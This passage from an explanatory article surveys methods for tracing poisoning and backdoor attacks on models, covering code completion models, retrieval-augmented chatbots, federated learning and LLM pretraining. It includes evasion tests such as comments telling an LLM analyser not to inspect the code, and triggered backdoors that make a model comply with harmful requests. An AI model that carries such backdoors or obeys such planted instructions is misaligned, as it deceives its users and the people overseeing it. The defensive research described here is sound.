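The experiments also show how much the report itself contributes. In the jinja2 tests, Gao, Quan and colleagues searched for the poison without a report. CodeQL, a tool that checks code for known flaws, missed between 47% and 100% of the poisoned files, and a language model looking for malicious code missed between 62% and 89%. But a report isn't enough if the method doesn't suit the data. Poison Forensics used the report and still missed between 17% and 89% across the three flaws, which the researchers attribute to poisoned code not forming a separate cluster.

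Two further tests used attackers who knew how CodeTracer works. One attacker padded the malicious functions with unrelated code to make them look less similar to the snippet, and CodeTracer missed 5% of the poisoned files. The other added comments telling the language model not to analyse the code, and CodeTracer missed 2%. The paper attributes the first result to CodeTracer examining each function separately, so that surrounding code can't hide the malicious part. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the attacker put the padding inside the malicious function. Both tests used only the jinja2 flaw, and heavier padding might evade CodeTracer more often.

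The length of the shortlist also limits CodeTracer, which missed up to 9% of the poison when the shortlist held 250 files instead of 500. It can't flag more files than the shortlist contains, so tracing an attack with thousands of poisoned files would require a longer shortlist, and the company wouldn't know in advance how many files were poisoned. A large training set seems to be less of a problem, since CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poison with 8 million clean files and the usual number of poisoned ones.

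### Retrieval systems

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a component called the retriever searches a database for the few texts that best match the user's question. The language model then receives these texts along with the question. An attacker who can add texts to the database can change the answers without changing the model's training data, so the added texts are not strictly poisoned training samples.

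Suppose an attacker wants a company's chatbot to give customers a false support number. In an attack called PoisonedRAG, each poisoned text has two parts. The first repeats or imitates the customer's question so that the retriever selects the text, and the second is written to make the model give the false number.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAGForensics, which starts from the user's question and the wrong answer. It needs the whole database and must be able to query the retriever and a language model, but it doesn't need either one's parameters. This suits companies that rent both from a vendor. The method works as follows:

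1. Retrieve the five texts that best match the question.
2. Give each text to a language model and ask whether it tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. Remove the texts that get a "yes" and retrieve five more from what remains.
4. Stop after finding five innocent texts.

If an attacker has planted five texts for the question, tracing the attack may require reading only about ten texts from a database of millions, because a poisoned text can affect the answer only if the retriever selects it. Training data cannot be narrowed down this way, because every sample has had some effect on the parameters and a poisoned sample need not resemble the affected input.

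The result is also much easier to check. An investigator can remove the suspect texts and ask the question again within seconds, whereas removing training samples has no effect until someone retrains the model. If the false answer disappears, deleting the texts may be enough to repair the system.

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks on three collections of questions, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. The 2.7% must refer only to the texts that RAGForensics examined, since 2.7% of a million-text database would be 27,000 texts. An adapted version of Poison Forensics, which used a language model to sort the retrieved texts into two groups, missed 29.5% to 63.3% of the PoisonedRAG texts.

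Attackers who knew how RAGForensics works had little success against it. In one test they added a sentence claiming that the poisoned text would lead to the correct answer, and in another they inserted the correct answer itself. RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of the poisoned texts in these tests and wrongly flagged at most 4.3% of the clean ones.

The researchers also use deletion to check whether poisoning caused the error. If the system gives the same wrong answer after the flagged texts are gone, they conclude that the error came from something else, such as the language model's own training. A company should therefore set the texts aside until it has repeated the question, so that it can restore them if the answer stays the same. A changed answer shows that the texts caused the error, but it doesn't prove that someone wrote them as an attack. An honest page with an old phone number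 would also lead the chatbot to give a wrong number, and RAGForensics would probably flag that page too.

The language model doesn't check whether the answer is true, so a false report could make RAGForensics remove accurate texts. The method also traces only the texts that affect the reported question, so poison aimed at other questions stays in the database. It can't trace attacks meant to produce random wrong answers, because there is no particular answer to look for in the texts.

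*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), by many of the same researchers, presents RAGOrigin, a later system for identifying which texts are responsible for a false answer. RAGOrigin adjusts how many retrieved texts it examines, then scores each one on its role in the retrieval and the answer. It clusters the scores to separate the suspicious ones from the rest, so it doesn't rely on a yes-or-no judgement of each text.

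Neither RAGForensics nor RAGOrigin works well on training data. When Gao, Quan and colleagues applied them to poisoned code, RAGForensics missed 24% to 89% of the poisoned files and RAGOrigin missed 46% to 94%. Both were designed for cases where a model retrieves the poison in response to the user's question. A code completion model retrieves nothing when it answers, so investigators have no short list of texts to start from.

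### Federated learning

In federated learning, participants send the server their changes to the model, called updates. A malicious participant can poison its own training data or send an update designed to plant a backdoor. Because the server never receives the training data, tracing can identify the participant but not the individual training samples.

FLForensics, developed by Jia and colleagues, starts from one affected input and its wrong label. During training, the server must have saved the shared model and every participant's update in some of the rounds. The default is every tenth round. The method then calculates how much each participant contributed to the wrong output:

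$$s_i=-\sum_{t}\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^{\top}g_t^{(i)}$$

Here $x$ is the affected input, $y$ is the wrong label, $w_t$ is the shared model in saved round $t$, $g_t^{(i)}$ is the update from participant $i$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\alpha_t$ is the size of the training step. An update that points against the gradient makes the wrong label more likely, so it adds to the participant's score. The sum of these contributions over all rounds approximates how much the participant helped the model learn the error.

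An honest participant with many examples of the wrong label will also score highly, so a high score alone doesn't show that a participant is malicious. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, $s_i'$, for the comparison input from its check for poisoning, by default a random image. The honest participant's updates tend to push any image towards the label, so both scores are high. A malicious participant has a high first score and a low second one, because its updates train the model to give this label only to the attacker's inputs.

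The method then forms the same groups as in that check and calculates the same ratio of second to first score for each group with a positive average first score. It identifies a group as malicious if its ratio is no higher than the ratio for all these groups combined.

At least one group always meets this condition, because the combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, and they can't all be above their average. The method will therefore assign blame whenever any group has a positive first score, so it is essential to check first whether an attack caused the error.

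Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks on each of five datasets, usually with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. It accused at most three honest participants in any test, and found every malicious participant in 13 of the 15 tests. In the other two, it missed two of 20 malicious participants and one of eight. Without the second score, it accused 10% to 16% of the honest participants in 13 of the tests.

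Older methods did worse, even though the researchers gave them access to the participants' data, which a real server wouldn't have. Poison Forensics accused at least one honest participant in 13 of the 15 tests, and 37.5% of honest participants in the worst case. This is probably because it treats data that legitimately supports the attacker's label as suspicious, as it did on unbalanced CIFAR-10. Data in federated learning is usually unbalanced because participants collect different things. Unbalanced data can also cause errors in FLForensics. In a test where each participant's data was concentrated more heavily in one class, it missed 15% of the malicious participants, though it accused no honest ones.

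Saving the updates took between 3 and 22 gigabytes in these tests, but the networks were small. Storage grows with the size of the model and the number of participants and saved rounds. Saving 150 rounds of updates from 100 participants would take about 210 terabytes for a language model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter. The server can reduce this by saving fewer rounds. With only 10 saved rounds on CIFAR-10, FLForensics still found every malicious participant but also accused three honest ones. The saved updates also create a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

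An attacker can try to hide by behaving honestly in some rounds. When malicious participants attacked in a random half of the rounds, FLForensics missed 10% of these participants, and the poison success rate fell from 68% to 55%. When they attacked in only a fifth of the rounds, it missed 35%, but the success rate fell to 20%. The researchers conclude that an attacker has to choose between staying hidden and being effective. They don't report a test in which the attacker knows which rounds the server will save and behaves honestly only in those. A server could guard against this by choosing the rounds at random and keeping the choice secret.

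### Training on private data

Hospitals or banks may want to train a model together without letting anyone see their data, including the organisation that runs the training. With secure multi-party computation, each data owner splits its data into pieces that are meaningless on their own and sends them to several servers. The servers can train a model together on the pieces, but no single server can read the data. Tracing has to work under the same restriction and mustn't reveal anything about individual samples, so UTrace, developed by Rose and colleagues, ranks the data owners.

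Data owners may have left or deleted their data by the time someone reports an error, so UTrace makes its records during training. At several checkpoints, it saves the model and a gradient for every training sample. Full gradients would take up far too much space, so UTrace keeps only the part for the last layer or two and multiplies it by a random matrix. This shortens the gradient but, on average, preserves the products needed to compare gradients. The servers store all of this in pieces too.

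When a client reports an input and its wrong label, UTrace compares the direction of the report's gradient with that of every saved gradient. This is the score that Hammoudeh and Lowd use to find the target of an attack. UTrace then gives each data owner the average of its $k$ highest sample scores:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{top-}k(S_i)_j$$

$S_i$ is the list of scores for owner $i$'s samples, and 32 was a good value for $k$ on CIFAR-10. An average over all the samples would hide a small attack. If an owner contributes 5,000 images and poisons 30 of them, the other 4,970 would almost entirely determine the owner's average. With $k=32$, the poisoned images can make up nearly the whole score.

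The main alternative, Camel, unlearns each owner's data in turn. This works poorly if several owners hold the same poison, because unlearning one owner's copy leaves the others in place. UTrace should work better in this case because it relies on the similarity between gradients, which doesn't depend on how many copies of a sample exist.

The results support this for some attacks. Besides the BadNets and Witches' Brew trials described earlier, Rose and colleagues tested Sleeper Agent and the subpopulation attack, which puts false labels on one kind of input. The next table shows how often UTrace and the unlearning method identified malicious owners among the ten data owners in these two attacks.

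| Attack | Malicious owners | UTrace | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | 1 | 72% | 92% |
| Subpopulation | 4 | 24% | 2% |
| Sleeper Agent | 1 | 35% | 79% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4 | 0.2% | 9% |

Unlearning was better at finding a single malicious owner, while UTrace was better when four owners shared the subpopulation attack. UTrace found almost none of the four owners behind the Sleeper Agent attack. Rose and colleagues suggest that improving the tracing of clean-label attacks may require more than one misclassified input or more information about the type of attack.

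Preparing the CIFAR-10 records took 1,372 hours, or about 57 days, with servers on a local network and protection against servers that actively cheat. Camel's preparation took about twice as long. After preparation, UTrace could trace a report in three to four minutes on the same network.

### The records each method needs

| Method | Report | Stored records | What it identifies | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
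| CodeTracer | Code prompt and malicious completion | Fine-tuning files | Training samples | Missed at most 3% of poisoned files; flagged 25–72 clean files out of 80,000 |
| RAGForensics | Question and wrong answer | Retrieval database | Texts in the database | Missed at most 3.2% of poisoned texts; flagged at most 2.7% of innocent texts examined |
| FLForensics | Input and wrong label | Shared models and participants' updates from some rounds | Participants | Found all malicious participants in 13 of 15 tests; accused at most three honest ones |
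| UTrace | Input and wrong label | Saved models and compressed gradients for every sample, all in pieces | Data owners | Identified a single malicious owner in 99.8% of BadNets trials and 50% of Witches' Brew trials |

A company would normally have the files that CodeTracer and RAGForensics need, so it can decide to use either method after a failure. FLForensics and UTrace depend on records that the servers must save during training, before anyone knows whether there will be an attack.

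### When the training data is out of reach

Many companies use a language model from a vendor that doesn't share its training data. They can't trace a bad output through that data, but they can often find out whether the problem comes from something they added themselves.

The company should first save the exact input, the output, the model version and any retrieved texts, because the vendor may change the model before the investigation ends. It can then repeat the input without the retrieved texts. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the company should run the input several times both with and without those texts. If the bad output disappears without them, the company's own database is the most likely source, and RAGForensics can search it without access to the vendor's model parameters.

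If the company has fine-tuned the model, it can also give the input to the vendor's original version. A correct answer from the original points towards the fine-tuning data but doesn't prove poisoning, since fine-tuning on unpoisoned data can also cause new errors. For a code model, the company could then use CodeTracer, which needs only the company's own files and the report.

If the original model fails in the same way, the company can't trace the cause any further. It can send the evidence to the vendor, block similar inputs or outputs, or switch to another model. If it has the model's parameters, it can scan for triggers, although a clean result wouldn't prove much. None of these steps requires knowing whether the error was deliberate.

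The vendor may also have trouble tracing the error, particularly if the poison is in the pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns. CodeTracer assumes that the pretrained model is clean, and the other methods in the table don't cover pretraining data either. A vendor could try CodeTracer's search on such data, since it needs no gradients, but the search would match many more clean documents. If clean documents matched as often as in the tests with 80,000 files, there would be between about 300,000 and 900,000 such matches in a collection of a billion documents. The vendor would need other evidence, such as records of where each document came from, to pick out the poisoned ones.

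## What additional affected inputs contribute

The tracing methods described so far start from a single bad output. A backdoor will often produce more, because anyone who knows the trigger can use it again. A developer with five or ten affected inputs can trace each one and compare the results, which rules out some of the clean samples that a single trace would wrongly flag. Several inputs may also reveal the trigger.

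### Keeping the samples that recur

The simplest way to combine affected inputs is to trace from each one separately and keep only the training samples that every trace flags. If the inputs carry the same trigger, the same poisoned samples should affect all of them. A clean sample that one trace flags by chance probably won't appear in the others.

A strict version of this rule, which requires a sample to appear on every list, can lose a lot of poison. Suppose each of five traces finds 80% of the poisoned samples and misses the rest at random. Only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the poison would appear on all five lists. If a sample could be absent from one list, the rule would catch 74%. Li and colleagues call their rule an intersection, but it requires a sample to appear only on nearly all the lists. Δ-Influence applies a similar tolerance to the altered copies of a single input.

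### One, five and ten inputs on Imagenette

Li and colleagues tested Δ-Influence with one, five and ten affected inputs on Imagenette, using BadNets and the frequency trigger. After each trace, they retrained the model without the flagged images. The counts of clean images in the table follow from the precision and recall figures and from the number of poisoned images in the paper's appendix, 858 for BadNets and 300 for the frequency trigger. (The main text gives 10% of the training set, which would be about 950.)

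| Attack | Affected inputs | Precision | Recall | Clean images flagged | Poison success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1 | 49.0% | 100% | 893 | 0.8% | 79.7% |
| BadNets | 5 | 66.7% | 100% | 428 | 0.5% | 80.0% |
| BadNets | 10 | 67.2% | 100% | 419 | 0.8% | 79.9% |
| Frequency trigger | 1 | 25.8% | 99.3% | 857 | 0% | 75.4% |
| Frequency trigger | 5 | 27.5% | 99.3% | 785 | 0.3% | 76.6% |
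| Frequency trigger | 10 | 28.7% | 99.3% | 740 | 0.3% | 75.0% |

The extra inputs contributed almost nothing to repair, because one input was enough to find practically all the poison and remove both attacks. According to the paper's captions, the additional inputs improved accuracy on clean images, but accuracy didn't rise steadily as inputs were added, and for the frequency trigger the model was slightly less accurate with ten inputs than with one. Differences this small could easily come from randomness in training.

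The extra inputs are more useful for identifying which images are poisoned. With one BadNets input, about half the flagged images were clean, and with five, about a third were. That helps an investigator who has to check the list by hand, but more than 400 clean images were still flagged. For the frequency trigger, nearly three-quarters of the flagged images were clean even with ten inputs.

### Why the gain stops

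Going from one BadNets input to five cleared 465 clean images, while going from five to ten cleared only nine more. Five inputs left 428 clean images wrongly flagged, but would have left almost none if the traces' errors had been independent. Imagenette has about 9,470 training images, of which about 8,610 were clean in this test, and the first trace wrongly flagged 10.4% of the clean ones. With independent errors, the chance that five traces would all flag a given clean image is $0.104^5$, which gives an expected 0.1 images in the whole dataset, or about five if the rule allowed one exception.

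The traces must therefore share many of their mistakes. A simple model fits the BadNets counts quite well. Suppose every trace flags the same 419 clean images, and each trace independently has a 5.8% chance of flagging each of the other 8,190 or so. A single trace then flags 893 clean images, and five traces have about 419 in common. Two inputs would already reduce the number to about 446, so the second input would bring most of the benefit. This estimate is rough because Li and colleagues did not test two inputs, and the 419 comes from the same results the model is meant to explain.

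For the frequency trigger, the shared mistakes were even more common. Using ten inputs instead of one removed only about 14% of the wrongly flagged clean images.

The most likely reason is that all the inputs have the same wrong label, so each trace may flag the same clean images that legitimately support that label. Adding more inputs with the same label can't correct this. A comparison input like the one in FLForensics might help, but nobody seems to have added one to Δ-Influence.

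Methods with more random errors benefit more from extra inputs. Plain EK-FAC scores had 22.1% precision with one BadNets input. When Li and colleagues averaged the scores over ten inputs, precision rose only to 26.6%, but when they flagged only the samples that scored highly for nearly all ten, it rose to 48.9%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 68.7% to 77.8%. This gain was much larger than for Δ-Influence because EK-FAC had removed about 3,000 clean images when it used one input.

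EK-FAC with ten inputs was about as precise as Δ-Influence with one. Δ-Influence recalculates the scores for altered copies of its single input, which had apparently already removed most of the random errors. That would leave fewer for additional real inputs to remove.

### Recovering the trigger from several inputs

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses several affected inputs to work out what the attacker added to them. It needs the poisoned model, ten images with the trigger, their correct and wrong labels, 100 clean images, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of network that produces realistic images. It doesn't need the training set because it doesn't trace poisoned training samples.

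Each affected image combines an original picture with a trigger, and the defender has neither one separately. Beagle starts with a poor guess at the trigger and improves it in a cycle:

1. Remove the guessed trigger from the affected image, and use the GAN to turn the remainder into a realistic picture $\tilde x$.
2. Remove this picture from the affected image to get a better guess at the trigger, $\tilde t$.
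3. Add the trigger to the reconstructed picture and to the clean images $x_v$, and adjust both guesses to reduce
$$L\big(F(\tilde x\oplus\tilde t),y_t\big)+L\big(F(x_v\oplus\tilde t),y_t\big)+L\big(F(\tilde x),y_v\big)+\alpha R.$$

Here $F$ is the model, $\oplus$ means adding the trigger to an image, $y_t$ is the attacker's label and $y_v$ is the correct one. The first two terms are small if the trigger produces the attacker's label on both kinds of image. The third is small if the model classifies the reconstructed image correctly without the trigger. $R$ measures how much the reconstruction differs from the affected image, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $R$.

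Some triggers, such as photo filters, change the whole image instead of covering part of it. For these, Beagle learns to calculate each pixel of the altered image from a 3-by-3 block of pixels in the original. It tries both forms of trigger and keeps the one that works better.

The triggers that Beagle recovered from ten affected inputs produced the attacker's label on 96% of images, compared with 45% for Februus, an older method that cuts the trigger out of one image at a time. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of having ten inputs, because Beagle also uses clean images to test candidate triggers, and Februus assumes that the trigger is a patch.

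A developer with the trigger can repair the model without finding any of the poisoned training samples. Cheng and colleagues stamped recovered triggers on CIFAR-10 images, kept the correct labels and trained the model a little further, using 1% of the original training data. Across ten attacks, the average poison success rate fell from 99.3% to 4.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.4% to 88.1%. The poison success rate fell below 5% for only six of the ten attacks.

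They also used the triggers to build scanners for other models. They recovered triggers from several poisoned models, grouped similar ones, and calculated the average and spread of properties such as size. Each scanner searches for a trigger much as Neural Cleanse does, but penalizes any candidate outside the usual range. For coloured polygons from 20 models, the usual size range was roughly 1,030 to 1,600 pixels.

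The extra information made a large difference for triggers that Neural Cleanse was not designed to find. One test used 20 clean models and 20 models with WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger slightly warps the image. Neural Cleanse classified 65% correctly, compared with 95% for a scanner built from three other WaNet models. But the scanners work poorly on new kinds of attack. One built from patch triggers detected none of 20 WaNet models.

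One affected input isn't enough for such a scanner, because a single trigger doesn't show how much triggers vary. Cheng and colleagues used three to 20 poisoned models per scanner, with ten images per model, for a total of 30 to 200 affected inputs.

It's less clear how many inputs a defender needs to recover one trigger. Several images help because the trigger is what they have in common, whereas a defender could split a single image into a picture and a trigger in many ways. The clean images and the GAN rule out some of these splits, so one input might be enough for a simple patch, but the main experiments all used ten inputs.

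### Sets of hundreds or thousands of examples

Li and colleagues cite two works as examples of methods that need a larger identified set than their own. Both works use influence functions, but neither deals with a planted attack, and the sets in these works do not consist of affected inputs in the usual sense.

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop language models from learning toxic language. It uses 10,000 toxic examples, each a prompt with a completion, to find the training text responsible. The examples come from a public benchmark because the model's own completions weren't toxic or varied enough. Since toxicity takes many forms, *IF-GUIDE* averages the gradients of all the examples and compares the training text with that average, rather than looking for text that influences every example.

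Having many affected inputs did not make up for a poor influence score. The first attempt was to score each training document against the average, delete the highest-scoring ones and retrain a small model. Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33%, but the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

IF-Guide, their improved method, also averages the gradients of non-toxic examples and subtracts the result. This keeps common words and punctuation, which support almost any output, from getting high scores. It then scores each token separately:

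$$S_{ij}=-\big(\bar g_{\text{tox}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}}\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x_{ij})$$

In this formula, $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability of the toxic and non-toxic completions, and $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th token of document $i$. A high score means that the token makes toxic completions more likely. (The paper leaves out the minus sign in its version, although its own definition of influence requires it.)

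IF-Guide selects up to 2% of the tokens and trains the model to give them a low probability, rather than deleting them. In a one-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 59.1% to 6.5%, though the model also became less fluent.

The second work is *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Developers often ask people to choose the better of two chatbot answers, then use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers. Some people tend to choose the longer or more flattering answer, even if it is worse. Min and colleagues simulated this in sets of 15,000 comparisons by reversing 6.56% of the choices to favour length and 4.17% to favour flattery.

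To find the reversed choices, the method used reference comparisons in which the preferred answer was good and free of the bias, 2,629 for length and 171 for flattery. A training comparison is suspicious if it makes the reward model worse at predicting the reference choices. This is the reverse of tracing from an affected input, where a sample is suspicious because it supports a wrong output. The method detected both biases better than the alternatives tested, including GPT-4o. In the original data, without any planted errors, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled.

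These sets are large because toxicity and a preference for long answers are general tendencies. One comparison in which someone chose the longer answer is weak evidence of that preference, since the answer may have been better. A backdoor with one trigger and one target label is much narrower, so the two works don't suggest that tracing it takes hundreds of examples. Larger sets could be more useful against poison that makes a model worse or more biased in general.

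### Attacks with only one target

A single-target attack such as Witches' Brew affects only one chosen input, so a developer who waits for a second will never get one. The lack of a second report is no reason to dismiss the first. Because of this limit, Li and colleagues could test five and ten inputs only on the two attacks that use triggers. Jia and colleagues note that some attacks on federated learning also target only one or a few chosen inputs.

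If the affected input has a visible trigger, the developer may be able to make more affected inputs. For example, if one image has an odd patch in the corner, the developer can copy the patch onto clean images and see whether the model gives them the same wrong label. If it usually does, the developer can make as many affected inputs as necessary and has much better evidence of a backdoor. The patch must not show something from the target class, because pasting a cat onto a photograph can make even a clean model answer "cat". This approach won't work for the Witches' Brew attack, which uses no trigger.

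### Inputs from different attacks

A developer who collects several bad outputs can't be sure they have the same cause. Suppose two attackers have poisoned the same model, and the developer pools five affected inputs from each attack. Traces of the first five inputs identify one set of poisoned samples, and traces of the other five identify a different set. No poisoned sample appears in nearly all ten traces, so their intersection may be empty even if every trace was accurate.

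The result could be worse if both attacks use the same target label. Clean images that support that label might appear on all ten lists, and the intersection would then contain only clean data. A developer who trusted the intersection would remove those images, leave both attacks in place and perhaps accuse an honest supplier.

Allowing one exception protects against one stray input but not two. If each of ten inputs has a 10% chance of coming from a different attack, there is a 26% chance that at least two do, in which case the rule discards the main attack's poison. Ordinary mistakes in the pool have the same effect. Averaging the scores is less fragile because a few stray inputs only dilute the result, but it was much less precise in the EK-FAC tests.

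Beagle has a similar weakness because it assumes that all the affected inputs from one model exploit the same backdoor. Cheng and colleagues report that it tolerates a few ordinary errors among those inputs. When they gave it 35 models with seven kinds of attack, it sorted the triggers into 11 groups, separating attacks of the same kind that used different trigger images. They didn't test whether it could sort inputs from two backdoors in the same model.

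It is safer to trace each input separately and compare the lists before combining them. In the BadNets test on Imagenette, a single trace flagged about 1,750 images, including all 858 poisoned ones, so two equally accurate lists from the same attack would share at least about half their entries. Lists from unrelated attacks should overlap much less. The developer can then group the inputs whose lists overlap strongly, apply the intersection rule within each group, and remove the samples that the rule identifies in any group. An input whose list matches no other should stay in a separate group, since it may be the only sign of a second attack.

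## How much of the poison must be found before retraining works

Even after comparing several traces, a developer will rarely have found every poisoned training sample. Retraining without the samples they have found may repair the model, or it may leave the attack as strong as before. The outcome depends on how many poisoned samples remain and on the type of attack, and it can also depend on which ones the developer found.

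### Corrective unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing the effect of some training data from a trained model. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy, so that a company could honour a person's request to delete their data. Such a request specifies exactly which data to remove, so the ideal solution is to retrain from scratch on everything else, because the new model never sees the deleted data. Most unlearning methods try to get a similar result with less computation.

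Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, describe a different problem. A developer discovers after training that someone has corrupted some of the data, but can identify only part of it. Corrective unlearning means removing the effect of the corrupted data under these conditions. If $S_m$ is the set of all corrupted samples and $S_f$ is the part that the developer has found, the identified fraction is

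$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}.$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1, retraining without $S_f$ is no longer the ideal, because the remaining data still contains corrupted samples and the new model can learn the same fault from them. A good repair must correct the model's outputs on the inputs the attack affects without making it less accurate on others.

Goel and colleagues assume that the known samples are a random selection from all the corrupted ones. This would hold if, for example, an auditor checked a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and recognised every poisoned image in it. With 500 poisoned images in the dataset, the auditor would find about 50, so $\alpha$ would be about 10%. The auditor could also roughly estimate the size of the attack, since 50 in a tenth of the data suggests about 500 in total. Tracing gives no such estimate, so a developer who relies on it usually doesn't know $\alpha$. But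 raising $\alpha$ by random checking is slow, because the auditor would have to check about 40,000 images to find 80% of the poison.

The developer could try to use the known samples to find the rest. Goel and colleagues expect this to work when the corruption is easy to recognise and the developer has many examples. Results from learning theory suggest that it may be impossible when the corruption is well hidden and the examples are few. Their main poisoning tests gave the defender at most 500 examples, fewer than the 3,072 numbers that make up each CIFAR-10 image. SAGE, the method that compares unchecked images with confirmed ones, has done well at this task, but it also has the help of a network trained on a separate dataset.

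### Retraining with some BadNets images left in

Goel and colleagues poisoned 500 images, or 1% of the training set, in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They turned about three pixels white in the bottom right corner of each poisoned image and gave them all the same label. They then treated a random 10% of the poisoned images as found, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. Each time, they retrained the model without those images and measured how often it gave the correct label to new images with the trigger.

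Retraining didn't help when $\alpha$ was below 80%, and even at 80% it didn't remove the attack. A developer who found 350 of the 500 images and fully retrained the model would therefore get a new model with the same backdoor.

The researchers also tested a different kind of corruption. They swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, which affected 10% of the training set, and did the same with maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100. Here, retraining gave steadily better results as $\alpha$ rose, so finding only half of the wrong labels still helped.

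Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, attribute the difference to how regular the corruption is. A few images with the same trigger and the same false label are enough to teach the model a general rule, which it then applies to any image with the trigger. When random images have random wrong labels, each one teaches the model little beyond a mistake about that image. Any that the developer misses do some damage, but it doesn't spread. Swapped cat and dog labels fall in between.

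One can measure regularity by leaving a corrupted sample out of training and checking whether the model still gives it the corrupted label. The model usually does so for an image with a trigger, because it has learned to link the trigger to that label from the other poisoned images, but usually not for a randomly mislabelled image.

How much of the poison must be found also depends on the type of trigger. Li and colleagues found that retraining could remove BadNets even when the defender missed some of the poisoned images, and that the attack tended to weaken as the defender found more of them. The frequency trigger survived unless the defender removed nearly all of the poison. They recommend the frequency trigger as a harder test for corrective unlearning than the BadNets attack that Goel and colleagues used.

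### From a fraction to a number of samples

Finding and removing 80% of 500 poisoned images leaves 100 in a training set of about 49,600. If those 100 are typical of the original 500, retraining on the remaining data is much like training on a dataset in which an attacker planted only 100 poisoned images. Experiments with small attacks are therefore also evidence about incomplete removal.

Suppose an attack needs at least $k$ poisoned samples to work and the attacker has planted $N$. Retraining can remove the attack only if fewer than $k$ remain, so the developer must find a share

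$$\alpha > 1 - \frac{k}{N}.$$

If $k$ were 100, the developer would have to find more than 80% of a 500-sample attack and more than 98% of a 5,000-sample attack. An attacker can therefore make incomplete removal less effective by planting more poison than the attack needs, although a larger attack may be easier to notice.

Nobody has measured $k$ precisely for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that 100 poisoned images are enough to sustain the attack. In the Δ-Influence tests, retraining removed the attack even though about four of the 500 poisoned images remained. $k$ is probably between four and 100, but the teams used different networks and triggers, and the four images that Δ-Influence missed may have been unusually weak.

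Goel and colleagues also report similar trends for attacks with 100 and 1,000 poisoned images. If finding 80% of the smaller attack wasn't enough, the 20 remaining images could sustain a backdoor. However, in the caption to these results, they state the 80% finding only for the attacks with 500 and 1,000 images, so the evidence that 20 images are enough is unclear.

### What 250 documents imply for removal

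*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a few leftover poisoned documents can affect a language model trained on a very large amount of text. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models more text in line with a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

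Each poisoned document began with an excerpt from ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's text (how unpredictable it is) with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

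The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the attack worked.

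This suggests a developer can't count on diluting the remaining poison with more clean data. It also means a small leftover share is not reassuring in itself. The next table applies the formula above to the gibberish attack, where 250 documents were enough and 100 were too few. The attack should survive if the developer finds no more than the share in the second column, and fail if they find at least the share in the third. The outcome between those two shares is unknown.

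| Documents planted | Share found that leaves 250 | Share found that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 60% |
| 500 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 98% |

The table assumes that the developer finds a random selection of the poison, as in Goel and colleagues' tests. It is a prediction from the results of Souly and colleagues, who did not test removing poison and retraining.

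The 250-document figure shouldn't be treated as a general rule for how much poison a developer can safely leave behind. In CIFAR-10, 100 images were enough to sustain a backdoor, while 100 documents were too few to create one in a language model. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and think more complex ones might require more data. They also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows.

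One of their experiments suggests another kind of repair, which is to continue training on clean text. They planted a backdoor in a model with 6.9 billion parameters that made it switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Once the attack worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They tried only three mixtures, too few to explain the differences. The method also requires text known to be clean, and a developer who has found only part of the poison still has the rest in the training set.

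### Repairing a model with 10% of the poison

A repair method can avoid the problem of leftover poison if it doesn't train on the remaining data. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) works this way. It starts from the poisoned model and looks for parameters that matter much more for the known poisoned samples than for the rest of the training set. For each parameter $\theta_k$ it calculates the ratio

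$$r_k = \frac{\text{importance of } \theta_k \text{ for the known poison}}{\text{importance of } \theta_k \text{ for the remaining data}},$$

where importance means how sensitive the loss is to that parameter. If $r_k$ is above a chosen threshold, SSD divides the parameter by an amount proportional to $r_k$, which brings it closer to zero.

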